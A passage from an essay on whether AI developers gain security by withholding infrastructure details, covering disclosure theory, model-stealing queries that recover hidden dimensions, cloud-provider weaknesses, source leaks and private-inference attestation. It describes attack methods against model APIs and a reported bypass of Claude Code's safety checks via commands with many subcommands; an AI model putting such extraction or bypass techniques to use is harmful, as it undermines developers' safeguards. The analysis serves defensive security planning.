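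Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers more than defenders when the defenders can reliably identify one another and have a chain of command to carry out fixes. It helps defenders more when many outsiders use a system and nobody can warn only the friendly ones. A developer's cluster is close to the first case, since the developer can tell its own staff about a problem directly. The software on the cluster is often closer to the second, since thousands of organisations may run Ray or PyTorch and all of them need to know about a flaw. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to hide which release it runs on which machines than to hide a flaw in the release itself.

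Some evidence suggests that disclosure can help attackers in practice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. The study concerns flaws, which attackers can use directly, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing a chip model or a framework's name.

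Companies also have competitive reasons to withhold information. In a 2006 follow-up, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treated the security and competitive motives as largely independent. A company may sincerely hold both, and may find the security motive easier to state in public.

Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government required the company to give competitors information about its interfaces but let it withhold data whose disclosure might harm security. According to Anderson, Microsoft then discovered that many more parts of its systems were relevant to security than anyone had thought.

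### Anderson's equivalence result

In a 2002 paper, Anderson challenged both sides of the argument about openness. He showed that, under standard assumptions about how testing improves software, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

Let t be the amount of testing a program has had, with testers removing each flaw as they find it. After a long period, the chance that the next test or attack finds a remaining flaw is roughly

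E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker's chance per attempt falls to K/(λt). But if the testers worked under the same handicap, they did only t/λ worth of effective testing. Putting t/λ in place of t gives

E ≈ K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t

so the two effects cancel. If λ is 5, a flaw that would have taken ten minutes to find takes fifty, for testers and attackers alike. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

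He did not conclude that openness never matters. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions, which helps economists see why real auctions often do not. His result similarly helps identify which assumptions fail in a particular case. It assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent and follow the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes them at once. The cancellation also requires attackers and testers to face the same handicap.

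A single private AI cluster violates most of these:

- **Shared handicap.** The developer's security staff know how they configured the cluster whether or not the company publishes it. Secrecy slows attackers without slowing these testers, so the chance of a successful attempt stays at K/(λt).
- **Enough flaws.** Anderson had in mind products with dozens or hundreds of known vulnerabilities. One cluster's configuration may contain only a handful of serious mistakes.
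- **Independence.** Engineers often copy the same settings to thousands of machines, so one mistake can appear on all of them.
- **Random discovery.** A thief who wants a model's weights will concentrate on whatever guards them.
- **Immediate repair.** A developer may put off an update that would interrupt a long training run.

Of these, the shared handicap matters most. Anderson considered commercial software that insiders first test with full access to the code. He argued that even if λ were 100, tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do far more testing than the insiders and restore the balance, but a private cluster has no such outside testers.

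A system would still be safer in the open if publication attracted enough outside testers to multiply total effective testing by more than λ. With λ at 5, testing would have to grow more than fivefold. That is plausible for code that many organisations run, but very unlikely for a chip count or the name of a building, because those give outsiders nothing to test.

Anderson also described an extreme case in which defenders can hardly win by testing alone. A system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find some flaw after about 1,000 hours, but a defender who spends a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that same flaw. The defender therefore needs to be able to notice an attack in progress, and withholding details can help with this.

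### Guessing among ten serving systems

Suppose an attacker knows that a developer uses one of ten serving systems, all equally likely, and has a working exploit for each. The attacker tries them in random order. The right one works immediately, while each wrong one has a 0.2 chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The numbers are invented.

If the developer's report names the system, the attacker starts with the right exploit and succeeds every time. If it does not, the attacker may make anywhere from zero to nine wrong attempts first. The chance of surviving k wrong attempts without detection is 0.8ᵏ, so the overall chance of success is the average of these:

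P = (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹)/10 = (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/(10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.45

Withholding one name has cut the attacker's chance from 100% to about 45%. The result changes greatly with the quality of the alarm:

| Chance of detecting each wrong attempt | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |

In this example, obscurity works by making the attacker do things that the defender may notice. Without an alarm, the attacker still succeeds after an average of 4.5 wrong attempts. That delay may be useful if the developer is about to install a fix, but otherwise it only wastes a little of the attacker's time.

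The benefit disappears if the attacker can identify the system without doing anything that could set off the alarm, perhaps from the wording of an error message. The attacker then goes straight to the right exploit, and the chance of success returns to 100% however good the alarm is. Before withholding the name of a serving system, a developer should therefore check whether its own public service reveals it.

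Popular software also makes guessing easier. If one of the ten systems had a 70% share and the other nine split the rest evenly, the attacker would try the popular one first. If each wrong guess had a 0.2 chance of raising the alarm, the attacker would succeed about 82% of the time, compared with 45% for ten equally likely systems. A developer gains more from keeping an unusual system secret than a popular one.

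Swire's point about repeated attacks also applies, since five independent attackers, each with a 45% chance of success, have about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Their chances would improve if they told one another which exploits had failed. The alarm is also useful only if someone responds to it. Swire noted that the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers each month in 2001, and staff who face that many may easily miss a serious one.

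### Four hard cases

Kerckhoffs's principle fairly clearly implies that a developer should not rely on keeping its chip model secret. The developer cannot replace thousands of chips after a leak, and suppliers and many employees know which ones it bought. It should therefore make sure its defences work against someone who knows the chip, for example by switching on error correction against Rowhammer. It could still leave the chip model out of a report as an extra precaution, but the benefit would be small, because an attacker who can run a program on the machine, as Rowhammer requires, can usually look up which chip it has.

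An alarm threshold is much more like a key. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and an alarm goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave the developer's network in a day. A thief who knows the threshold can take 49 gigabytes a day and finish in three weeks. Without that knowledge, the thief might take only 5 gigabytes a day to be safe, which would require 200 days and leave far more time for someone to notice.

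Few people need to know the threshold, and the developer can change it in minutes. A silent alarm also resembles what Swire called a hidden camera, because an attacker can pass it without learning that it is there. Swire used the comparison to argue that intrusion detection should generally stay hidden, even where openness suits firewalls and packaged software. A developer can therefore publish that it limits outgoing data but keep the threshold secret. If three weeks would be too short, though, the developer needs another defence, since someone may learn the threshold.

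A **decoy server** has no real work to do, so any connection to it is suspicious. Although it depends completely on deception, using one is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because it adds obscurity to the real servers' defences, which should protect them just as well if an attacker recognises the decoy. A decoy is one of Swire's hidden pits. Once an attacker has discovered it, the developer has to move or disguise it to regain the benefit, and Swire recommended changing such defences unpredictably. A report could mention that decoys exist, which might make intruders more hesitant, but identifying them would defeat their purpose.

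An **internal hostname**, the name of a machine on a private network, is a poor secret, and a developer that needs its hostnames to stay secret has a badly designed network. Hostnames appear in logs and scripts that many employees can read, and changing one may break other programs. An intruder already inside the network can often find them by querying its directory, and the query looks like ordinary traffic.

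Removing a hostname from a report is still sensible. The name may save an intruder some searching, and readers usually learn just as much from a description such as "a test server".

### Describing security practices

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, calls for more information about how developers acquire data, keep models safe and secure, test them before release and track their effects afterwards. Of these topics, an attacker would most want to know about security practices, so a developer might justify withholding them by arguing that obscurity makes its systems safer.

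That reason is weak for models that the public can use. Millions of people can send requests to such a model, observe the answers and share what they learn, which meets all of Swire's conditions for repeated attacks. If a safety filter works only because nobody knows which phrases it blocks, users will soon find phrases that it misses.

The reason for withholding details is stronger for a private training cluster, because outsiders cannot freely experiment on it, each failed attack may alert the staff, and the developer can change some of the cluster's secrets.

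Even for such a cluster, a developer can describe its security practices in some depth without publishing the settings. It can say what its alarms cover, who responds to them and how often outsiders test them. If a developer cites obscurity as a reason to say nothing about its security practices, readers have to assume that the defences exist.

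## How long a withheld detail stays secret

The case for withholding a detail depends partly on attackers having no equally easy way to learn it, which needs checking separately for each kind of detail. A detail needs to stay secret only as long as it would be useful to an attacker, which is far longer for a building's address than for a software version.

### Probing a live service

The best-measured case is the hidden dimension, a detail of model design that developers withhold alongside hardware details. At each step, a language model produces a list of numbers, its hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The hidden dimension is the length of that list, and it usually rises with the model's total size. OpenAI did not publish it for its commercial models, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production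 Language Model*, recovered it for five of them by sending queries through the public interface.

The method works because a vocabulary is much larger than a hidden state. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. Each list of scores is W times a hidden state, so the lists can vary in only h independent directions, even though each has 32,000 entries. If the hidden state had two numbers and the vocabulary three tokens, every list of scores would lie on the same plane in three-dimensional space.

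An outsider can estimate a model's hidden dimension, h, by collecting the scores for more than h random prompts, stacking them in a table and counting the independent rows. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047.

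OpenAI's interface did not return full lists of scores. It gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias B to the score of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside R, the token the model already favoured. If y is a reported log probability and z the hidden score, then for each boosted token i

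z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

because the term that converts scores into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the whole list, up to a constant that does not matter.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
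| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI had permitted the experiment and confirmed that all five answers were exactly right. At its request, the researchers agreed not to publish the figures for the two GPT-3.5 models, but they published the other three because OpenAI had retired those models. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the matrix W, up to a transformation, for less than $20. They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, so the result is better evidence of how long secrets last than of what an attacker gains from them.

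Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another team, led by Matthew Finlayson, found the same weakness at about the same time, so the number would not have stayed secret for long even if one group had kept quiet.

Two years later, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the restrictions had achieved. The paper assumed an interface that returns the log probability of only the token the model produces and accepts no bias. Its method, NightVision, uses strange prompts that make the model choose tokens almost at random, and repeats each prompt until the same large set of tokens has appeared under many prompts. This gives a table like Carlini's, but noisier. Across 32 open models,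 the average error in the estimated hidden dimension was 23%, and the estimate was exactly right for four.

NightVision also estimates the number of layers from how long a model takes to begin its answer. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues found that this time is roughly

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension. They fitted α and β to models they knew, then solved for L. The value of β depends partly on the chips and the serving software, so a developer that hides these makes the estimate less reliable. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average errors in layers and total size were about 50%.

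The restrictions had therefore made the withheld detail more expensive to recover without fully protecting it. NightVision typically needed between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier method. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a rough answer would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. That would deter a hobbyist, but it might not deter a rival company or a government. Ellis and colleagues tested no commercial models, and their largest had 30 billion parameters, so the cost for a leading model could be quite different.

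Other methods need only the text of a model's answers, which a company cannot withhold from its customers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions about obscure facts. A model cannot deduce the year a small organisation was founded, so it has to store it, which takes about 9 bits for a year between 1500 and 2025. The more of these questions a model answers correctly, the larger it probably is. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes a related test based on how much well-known text a model can recite, and gives lower bounds on the size of 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. These bounds give competitors a starting point, though not the models' actual sizes.

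Queries can sometimes reveal the chip as well. Chips and compilers differ in the order in which they add and round numbers, and this changes the last digits of a model's output. For example, if a machine adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 and rounds to a whole number after each addition, it gets 102 in one order and 101 in another. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used these differences to identify the chip behind a model with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had their own copy of the model. Without a copy, their accuracy was at best three times that of guessing. They could not distinguish two Nvidia chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, whose arithmetic is the same.

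An outsider who queries a cloud company's service can check fairly well which chip runs an open model, but learns much less about the chip running a closed one. The queries reach only the machines that serve the finished model, not the training cluster, which may use other chips in another building.

### Renting from the same provider

A customer who rents machines sees far more than one who sends queries. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis, a research company, tested 25 cloud providers that specialise in AI. Between April and July 2026, its staff examined 32 clusters with an ordinary customer's access. They used standard diagnostic tools, public descriptions of known flaws (some more than three years old) and AI models with their normal safeguards on.

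On one cluster, a routine query on InfiniBand, the fast network that links the machines, returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers. The provider had created a separate partition for its new customer but left the default one active. On another cluster, the same customer had rented only four machines but could find 80 on the network.

A third provider's monitoring dashboard came with an access key that could read every customer's records, including chip usage, project names, firewall measurements and request counts for deployed models. The customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Even if a developer renting there had removed every hostname and project name from its papers, a stranger with an account could still have read them through the dashboard.

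Software versions were just as exposed, because a customer with access to a machine can check which release it runs. SemiAnalysis publishes a free program that compares the installed versions with a list of safe minimums. One low-rated provider failed all four checks shown, with outdated CUDA, Docker, container and network-card software. Some of the software on a different provider's cluster was more than two years old, and in an afternoon the testers built a working attack there that ran code in another customer account, which they also owned.

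The article does not give the share of the 25 providers that had each fault, so it is better evidence of which faults can occur at these companies than of how common they are. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this market and has an interest in dramatic findings. The leading AI developers are partly protected because they generally rent whole machines without the provider's software and usually give the provider read-only access to their systems. The results apply more directly to smaller developers on shared clusters.

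After SemiAnalysis published an earlier finding about visible endpoints, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or rephrase the sentence, saying it could damage "brand perception". The provider said its engineers had already fixed the fault. By then the request was plainly commercial, although the sentence concerned security.

### Job advertisements, suppliers and satellite images

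Some details become public because other people need to know them. An employer hiring engineers who know a certain framework has to name it in the advertisement, but can leave out the version and settings. Suppliers like to announce large orders, as Jensen Huang did for the system behind GPT-6 Astra. A developer can ask a supplier to keep quiet, but a publicly listed supplier may have to tell investors about a large contract.

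A data centre is even harder to hide. Its builders need planning permission and a grid connection, and often a permit for backup generators. Satellite images show the halls, the cooling equipment and the substation. Nanos and colleagues mention that SemiAnalysis keeps a commercial database of more than 6,000 data centre sites worldwide, so a buyer may not have to search. A large site also takes many months to build, which gives outsiders time to find it before the first chip arrives. The Midwest location that OpenAI and its partners left out of their 2025 announcement was unlikely to stay secret for long after construction began.

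An outsider can also turn a site's power supply into an estimate of its chip count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permit gives a site 300 megawatts, that a fifth of this goes on cooling and other overheads, and that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network. The site can then run about

300,000 kW × 0.8 / 1.5 kW = 160,000 chips

If each chip draws between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, the site could hold 120,000 to 200,000 chips. That estimate would be precise enough for most competitors and any saboteur. It assumes the site is full, so it will be too high if half the halls are still empty, and it does not reveal which hall holds the training cluster.

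### Insiders and accidents

The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to disclose it. If n people know it and each has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives t years is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. If p is 0.5%, a secret shared by 200 people has about a 37% chance of lasting one year and a 5% chance of lasting three. If only five people share it, those chances rise to 98% and 93%. Hundreds of employees and contractors may know which chips a developer uses, while only a handful need to know the threshold that triggers an alarm.

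People are also more likely to reveal something they object to, so an employee would have much less reason to send a journalist a firewall setting than a policy they disagreed with. On 29 April 2026, NHS England, which runs England's public health service, told its staff to make its public code private. The instruction stayed secret for only a few days. Several insiders told Terence Eden, who had worked on open source for the British government, and he published the news in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026). Journalists also saw the instruction, and Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes its central rule, that all code repositories "must be private by default" from 11 May.

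Accidents can release far more than an insider would. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on customers' own computers, so they already had the program, but in a scrambled form that is hard to read. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on the npm registry and mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that lets readers recover the original code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found the file and posted the recovered code. The code ran to more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files and included signs of unreleased features.

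Developers put copies of the code on GitHub within hours, TechSpot reported. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. The company sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, and some developers responded by rewriting the code in other programming languages. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials.

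Within days of the leak, Adversa AI, a security company, reported a serious flaw in Claude Code that let a command with more than 50 subcommands bypass its safety checks. A developer would hope to keep a limit like this from attackers. Criminals also used the publicity around the leak to spread malware, which required no knowledge of the code. None of these early reports described a break-in at Anthropic that relied on the leaked source.

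Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Code in 2025 and corrected it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that days before the 2026 leak, the company had also left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. A developer planning to rely on secrecy should allow for such accidents even if it trusts all its staff.

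### What AI changes

AI makes most of these routes easier. A person might need weeks to read a company's papers, job advertisements and permit applications and fit the details together, whereas an AI agent can do much of this in hours. Combining minor details from several publications used to take an attacker a lot of work, and each year a developer can rely less on that work to keep a detail secret.

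Closed software is also easier to study than it used to be. Britain's Government Digital Service pointed out in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) that attackers do not need the source code to find a flaw. They can probe a running service, feed it random inputs until something breaks, or analyse the compiled program, and AI speeds up all of this. The agency accepted that source code still gives attackers a modest advantage, and that AI may increase it.

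When AI speeds up attackers, secrecy can become more or less valuable, depending on whether a developer wants to multiply the time an attacker needs or add a fixed number of hours to it. If an attacker needs 100 hours to find a flaw with the source code and 400 hours without it, secrecy makes the flaw take four times as long to find and delays the attacker by 300 hours. If AI cuts those times to 2 hours and 40 hours, because it helps most when it can read the source, secrecy makes the flaw take twenty times as long to find but delays the attacker by only 38 hours.

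An attacker choosing among many targets will care about the ratio, and may skip the closed program for an open one. An attacker set on one particular developer will care more about the delay, and a 38-hour delay will not help a company that takes two weeks to install a fix. The numbers are invented, but the leading AI developers are clearly among the targets that some attackers will pursue almost regardless of the effort required.

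Restricting access to the strongest models delays the spread of their capabilities only briefly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched this. By July the institute judged that the best models anyone could download were performing like closed models released four or five months earlier. Kimmich and John conclude in *Open by Default After AI* (2026) that closing code because of one restricted model gains only a few months.

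Public statistics show less of an effect than these tests would suggest. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected a surge in reported flaws in software such as PyTorch, Docker and Nvidia's chip driver, and found none. They did find a statistically significant rise in reports at organisations in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had selected for early use of Mythos Preview for defence. But those organisations may have wanted to advertise their fixes, and SemiAnalysis had run so many comparisons that a few were likely to look significant by chance.

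The count may also miss flaws that AI finds. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, argued that flaws detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", since anyone with the same model can find them too. If so, a flaw in public code may now stay secret for less time than a withheld chip count.

### Organisations that closed their code

In April 2026, the scheduling software company Cal.com announced that it would stop publishing its code, after five years of doing so. Pumfleet gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He argued that because AI can now search open code systematically for weaknesses, publishing it is like handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company released a separate version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

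Pumfleet also disclosed that Cal.com had already rewritten major parts of the code it runs, including login and data handling. The public version was therefore a worse guide to the live service than his comparison implies, so closing it removed less risk. But Cal.com has a better chance of keeping the rewritten parts secret than code that strangers copied years ago.

Critics replied that defenders can use the same tools. It's FOSS accepted that AI can find flaws in open code but objected that Cal.com had treated the technology only as a tool for attackers. FOSS Force called the decision security through obscurity and predicted that it would fail. That label fits only if Cal.com relies mainly on keeping its code hidden, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether it does.

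Researchers with access to Mythos warned NHS England that the model could find serious flaws in open-source software used across the health service, according to PSL Hub, a patient safety site relaying a report in the Health Service Journal. But Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who had found the flaws, said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". Digital Health News reported that some security specialists supported the restriction as a cautious step.

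Eden objected that outsiders had already copied the code, that AI tools work just as well on closed software, and that most of the repositories held things like data sets, guidance and page designs, which could hardly lead to a break-in. He had helped to back up every repository so that others could republish them. The Free Software Foundation Europe added in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers could still examine the running systems and the outside components those systems depend on.

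Eden's second objection goes further than the Government Digital Service's assessment that source code gives a modest advantage. His first is correct on the day a repository is closed but weakens with time, because an old copy matches the live system less and less. If a team replaces 15% of its code every month, about 14% of the copied version is still in use after a year, compared with about 69% if it replaces 3% a month. Closing a repository is therefore most effective at hiding code that a team is actively rewriting. It does very little to hide neglected code, which is more likely to contain old flaws.

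The Government Digital Service published its advice on 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline. It told departments to keep code open by default and warned that closing it might not remove a capable attacker's access to it. NHS England continued anyway. By late November, it and related organisations had withdrawn roughly a third of their repositories, including at least 152 since the start of September, according to *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026).

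### Which details keep

A detail tends to stay secret if few people need it, it leaves no trace outside the developer's network, and the developer can replace it after a leak.

| Detail | Cheapest way to learn it | How well it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Site of a large data centre | Permits, satellite images, commercial databases | Badly, and often not until it opens |
| Chip family | Supplier announcements, employees | Badly |
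| General framework | Job advertisements, published code | Badly |
| Number of chips | An estimate from the power supply | A rough figure leaks early, the exact one later |
| Size of a public model | Queries to the service | Roughly the same as the number of chips |
| Software release | An account on a shared cluster, or probing | Until someone looks, though it soon goes out of date |
| Internal names | A packaging mistake, a misconfigured network | Fairly well on a private cluster |
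| Security settings and thresholds | An insider or an intrusion | Well, and the developer can change them |

The Government Digital Service makes a similar distinction for public code. It favours openness but tells departments to leave out internal hostnames, network address ranges, the addresses of administration pages, and security thresholds where publishing them would make an attack materially easier. These details are specific to one system, and an outsider cannot deduce them from the kind of chip or framework it uses.

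How long a withheld detail stays secret depends on who runs the machines. A developer with its own cluster can reasonably hope to keep its hostnames private for years. A developer that rents part of a shared cluster should first check, from a second customer account, whether other customers can already read them.

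## How publishing a design can improve security

A developer that publishes a design hopes that outsiders will find and report flaws its own staff missed, that it can fix those flaws before attackers exploit them, and that other organisations will learn from the experience. Publication makes a system safer only if these benefits outweigh the help it gives attackers.

Private inference services provide some of the best recent evidence that publishing a design can improve security. These services perform inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and are designed so that even the company operating the machines cannot read its customers' prompts. To make that promise believable, these companies publish much more about their tooling than most AI developers do.

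### What has to go right

Outsiders may think of mistakes that a system's builders did not test for. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw that a researcher called KTibow found in the encryption of Venice, a company that resells private inference. The customer's app sent the key for encrypting the model's answer in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrote on every request. An insider at Venice or an intruder could have substituted a different key and read the answers.

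Few outsiders may look at a published design, and those who do may overlook the same problems. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. If each reviewer had an independent 10% chance of finding it, four would have a 34% chance between them and twenty would have an 88% chance. Real reviewers probably do worse, because they tend to check the same places. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 audit by the company zkSecurity of a component that several of them share.

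Outsiders cannot run a developer's internal cluster, so few will review its layout for free. If the developer publishes the layout, attackers may be almost the only people who read it closely. The developer would do better to pay reviewers and show them the layout privately.

Someone who finds a flaw may sell or use it instead of reporting it. Many companies therefore offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, but Miller knew of no private inference provider with a bounty that covered this software.

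Outsiders can sometimes catch a problem without seeing a system's design. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen prompts from three providers. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, stopped using all three.

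One of the three was apparently Phala, which offers only private inference. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protections. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems at Phala. Outside scrutiny had worked in that case, but Phala had not made sure the problem stayed fixed.

Other organisations can learn from a published flaw, but so can attackers, so it matters a great deal who hears first.

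### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between silence and immediate publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a date for publishing it. The maker prepares a fix, and users get some time to install it before the finder publishes an account of the flaw.

Most people who find a flaw give the maker a deadline to fix it before they publish, because a maker that faces no publicity may do nothing. One company spent nine months arguing over which department was to blame. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits up to another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can update.

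A long disclosure deadline is risky if other people are likely to find the same flaw. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance each day that an attacker would find it independently, the chance that no attacker had found it would be 87% after two weeks (0.99¹⁴) but only 40% after 90 days (0.99⁹⁰). AI tools that search code for flaws probably raise the daily chance, which is an argument for shorter deadlines. They can also help makers write fixes faster, though users still have to install the fixes.

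### How attestation works

A company that offers private inference can publish good code and then run something else. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which code a machine is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area inside a computer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to designing private inference services, describes hardware that makes the enclave's memory unreadable even to the machine's own operating system and switches off the debugging tools an administrator could use to look inside.

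A typical private inference service works as follows:

1. The operator publishes its software along with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and adds it to a running record.
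3. The hardware signs the record with a private key that should never leave it. The signed statement also covers a public encryption key whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
4. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the record with the published fingerprints.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
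6. Public logs keep the signed statements and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

The running record in the second step usually follows a simple rule:

r′ = H(r ‖ H(c))

Here c is the next piece of software, H is the function that calculates fingerprints, r is the record so far, r′ is the new record, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Each record depends on all the earlier ones, so an attacker who tampers with the firmware that loads first will change the final record, and cannot load anything afterwards that changes it back.

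Customers still have to trust the hardware. An attacker who steals the signing key, or exploits a chip that measures the software wrongly, can produce a convincing but false statement about which code is running. A valid statement identifies the code but does not show that it is free of flaws.

The same technique can protect a model from the company that hosts it. The model's owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine that attests to running approved code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommended this kind of protection, where available, for models that need its top two security levels.

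Attestation conflicts with the usual advice to withhold software versions. Customers can check a program's fingerprint without seeing the program, but this confirms only that the server runs what the operator listed. They can't judge whether the program protects them unless someone they trust reads the exact version in use.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple went further than most companies in publishing the software for a private AI service, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it promised to publish software images of every production build (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple therefore cannot quietly skip publishing a build, because a server running unlisted software would receive no requests.

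Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) announced the release of a detailed security guide, the source code for some important components, and a research environment. The environment runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with only minor changes, so outsiders can modify the software and try attacks. Apple offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack, in which an outsider runs code of their choice with any permissions they like, and up to $50,000 for showing that a configuration mistake exposed data.

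Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher using these tools found a serious flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrative rights and send the server's activity logs elsewhere. The published source code contained a useful clue, an empty function that was meant to validate part of the configuration.

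Apple paid the researcher $150,000, which was also the advertised maximum for attacks on request data from a privileged position on the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, describes the flaw as exploitable only by an attacker in such a position. The entry listed a repaired release by 18 May, more than ten weeks before Sentry published its account on 31 July.

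Supporters of openness can cite this as a very good example of coordinated disclosure. An outsider found a flaw that Apple had missed, reported it, received a large payment and published only after the flaw was fixed. But few developers can offer rewards or prestige like Apple's, and one success doesn't show how many flaws other readers missed.

Apple also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the controls on its system for provisioning the service. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the public version of that audit, covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such an auditor can inspect internal procedures that a researcher with a copy of the software cannot see, but does not usually search the code for flaws.

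In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for these machines too, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker cannot forge it by stealing one signing key.

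Apple named the chips, but InfoQ (2026) reported that the capacity, the Google Cloud regions and the financial terms were undisclosed. A user's device does not need any of these to check the software. The financial terms are a commercial matter, but Apple could have withheld the regions for commercial or security reasons.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google took a different route with its own private AI service, relying more on a hired reviewer and less on public inspection. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, summarise a review by NCC Group, a security company. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it between the spring and autumn of 2025:

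| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Overall architecture | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 |
| Selected components, including the relay that hides users' internet addresses | 44 |
| Writing and checking the public summary | 15 |

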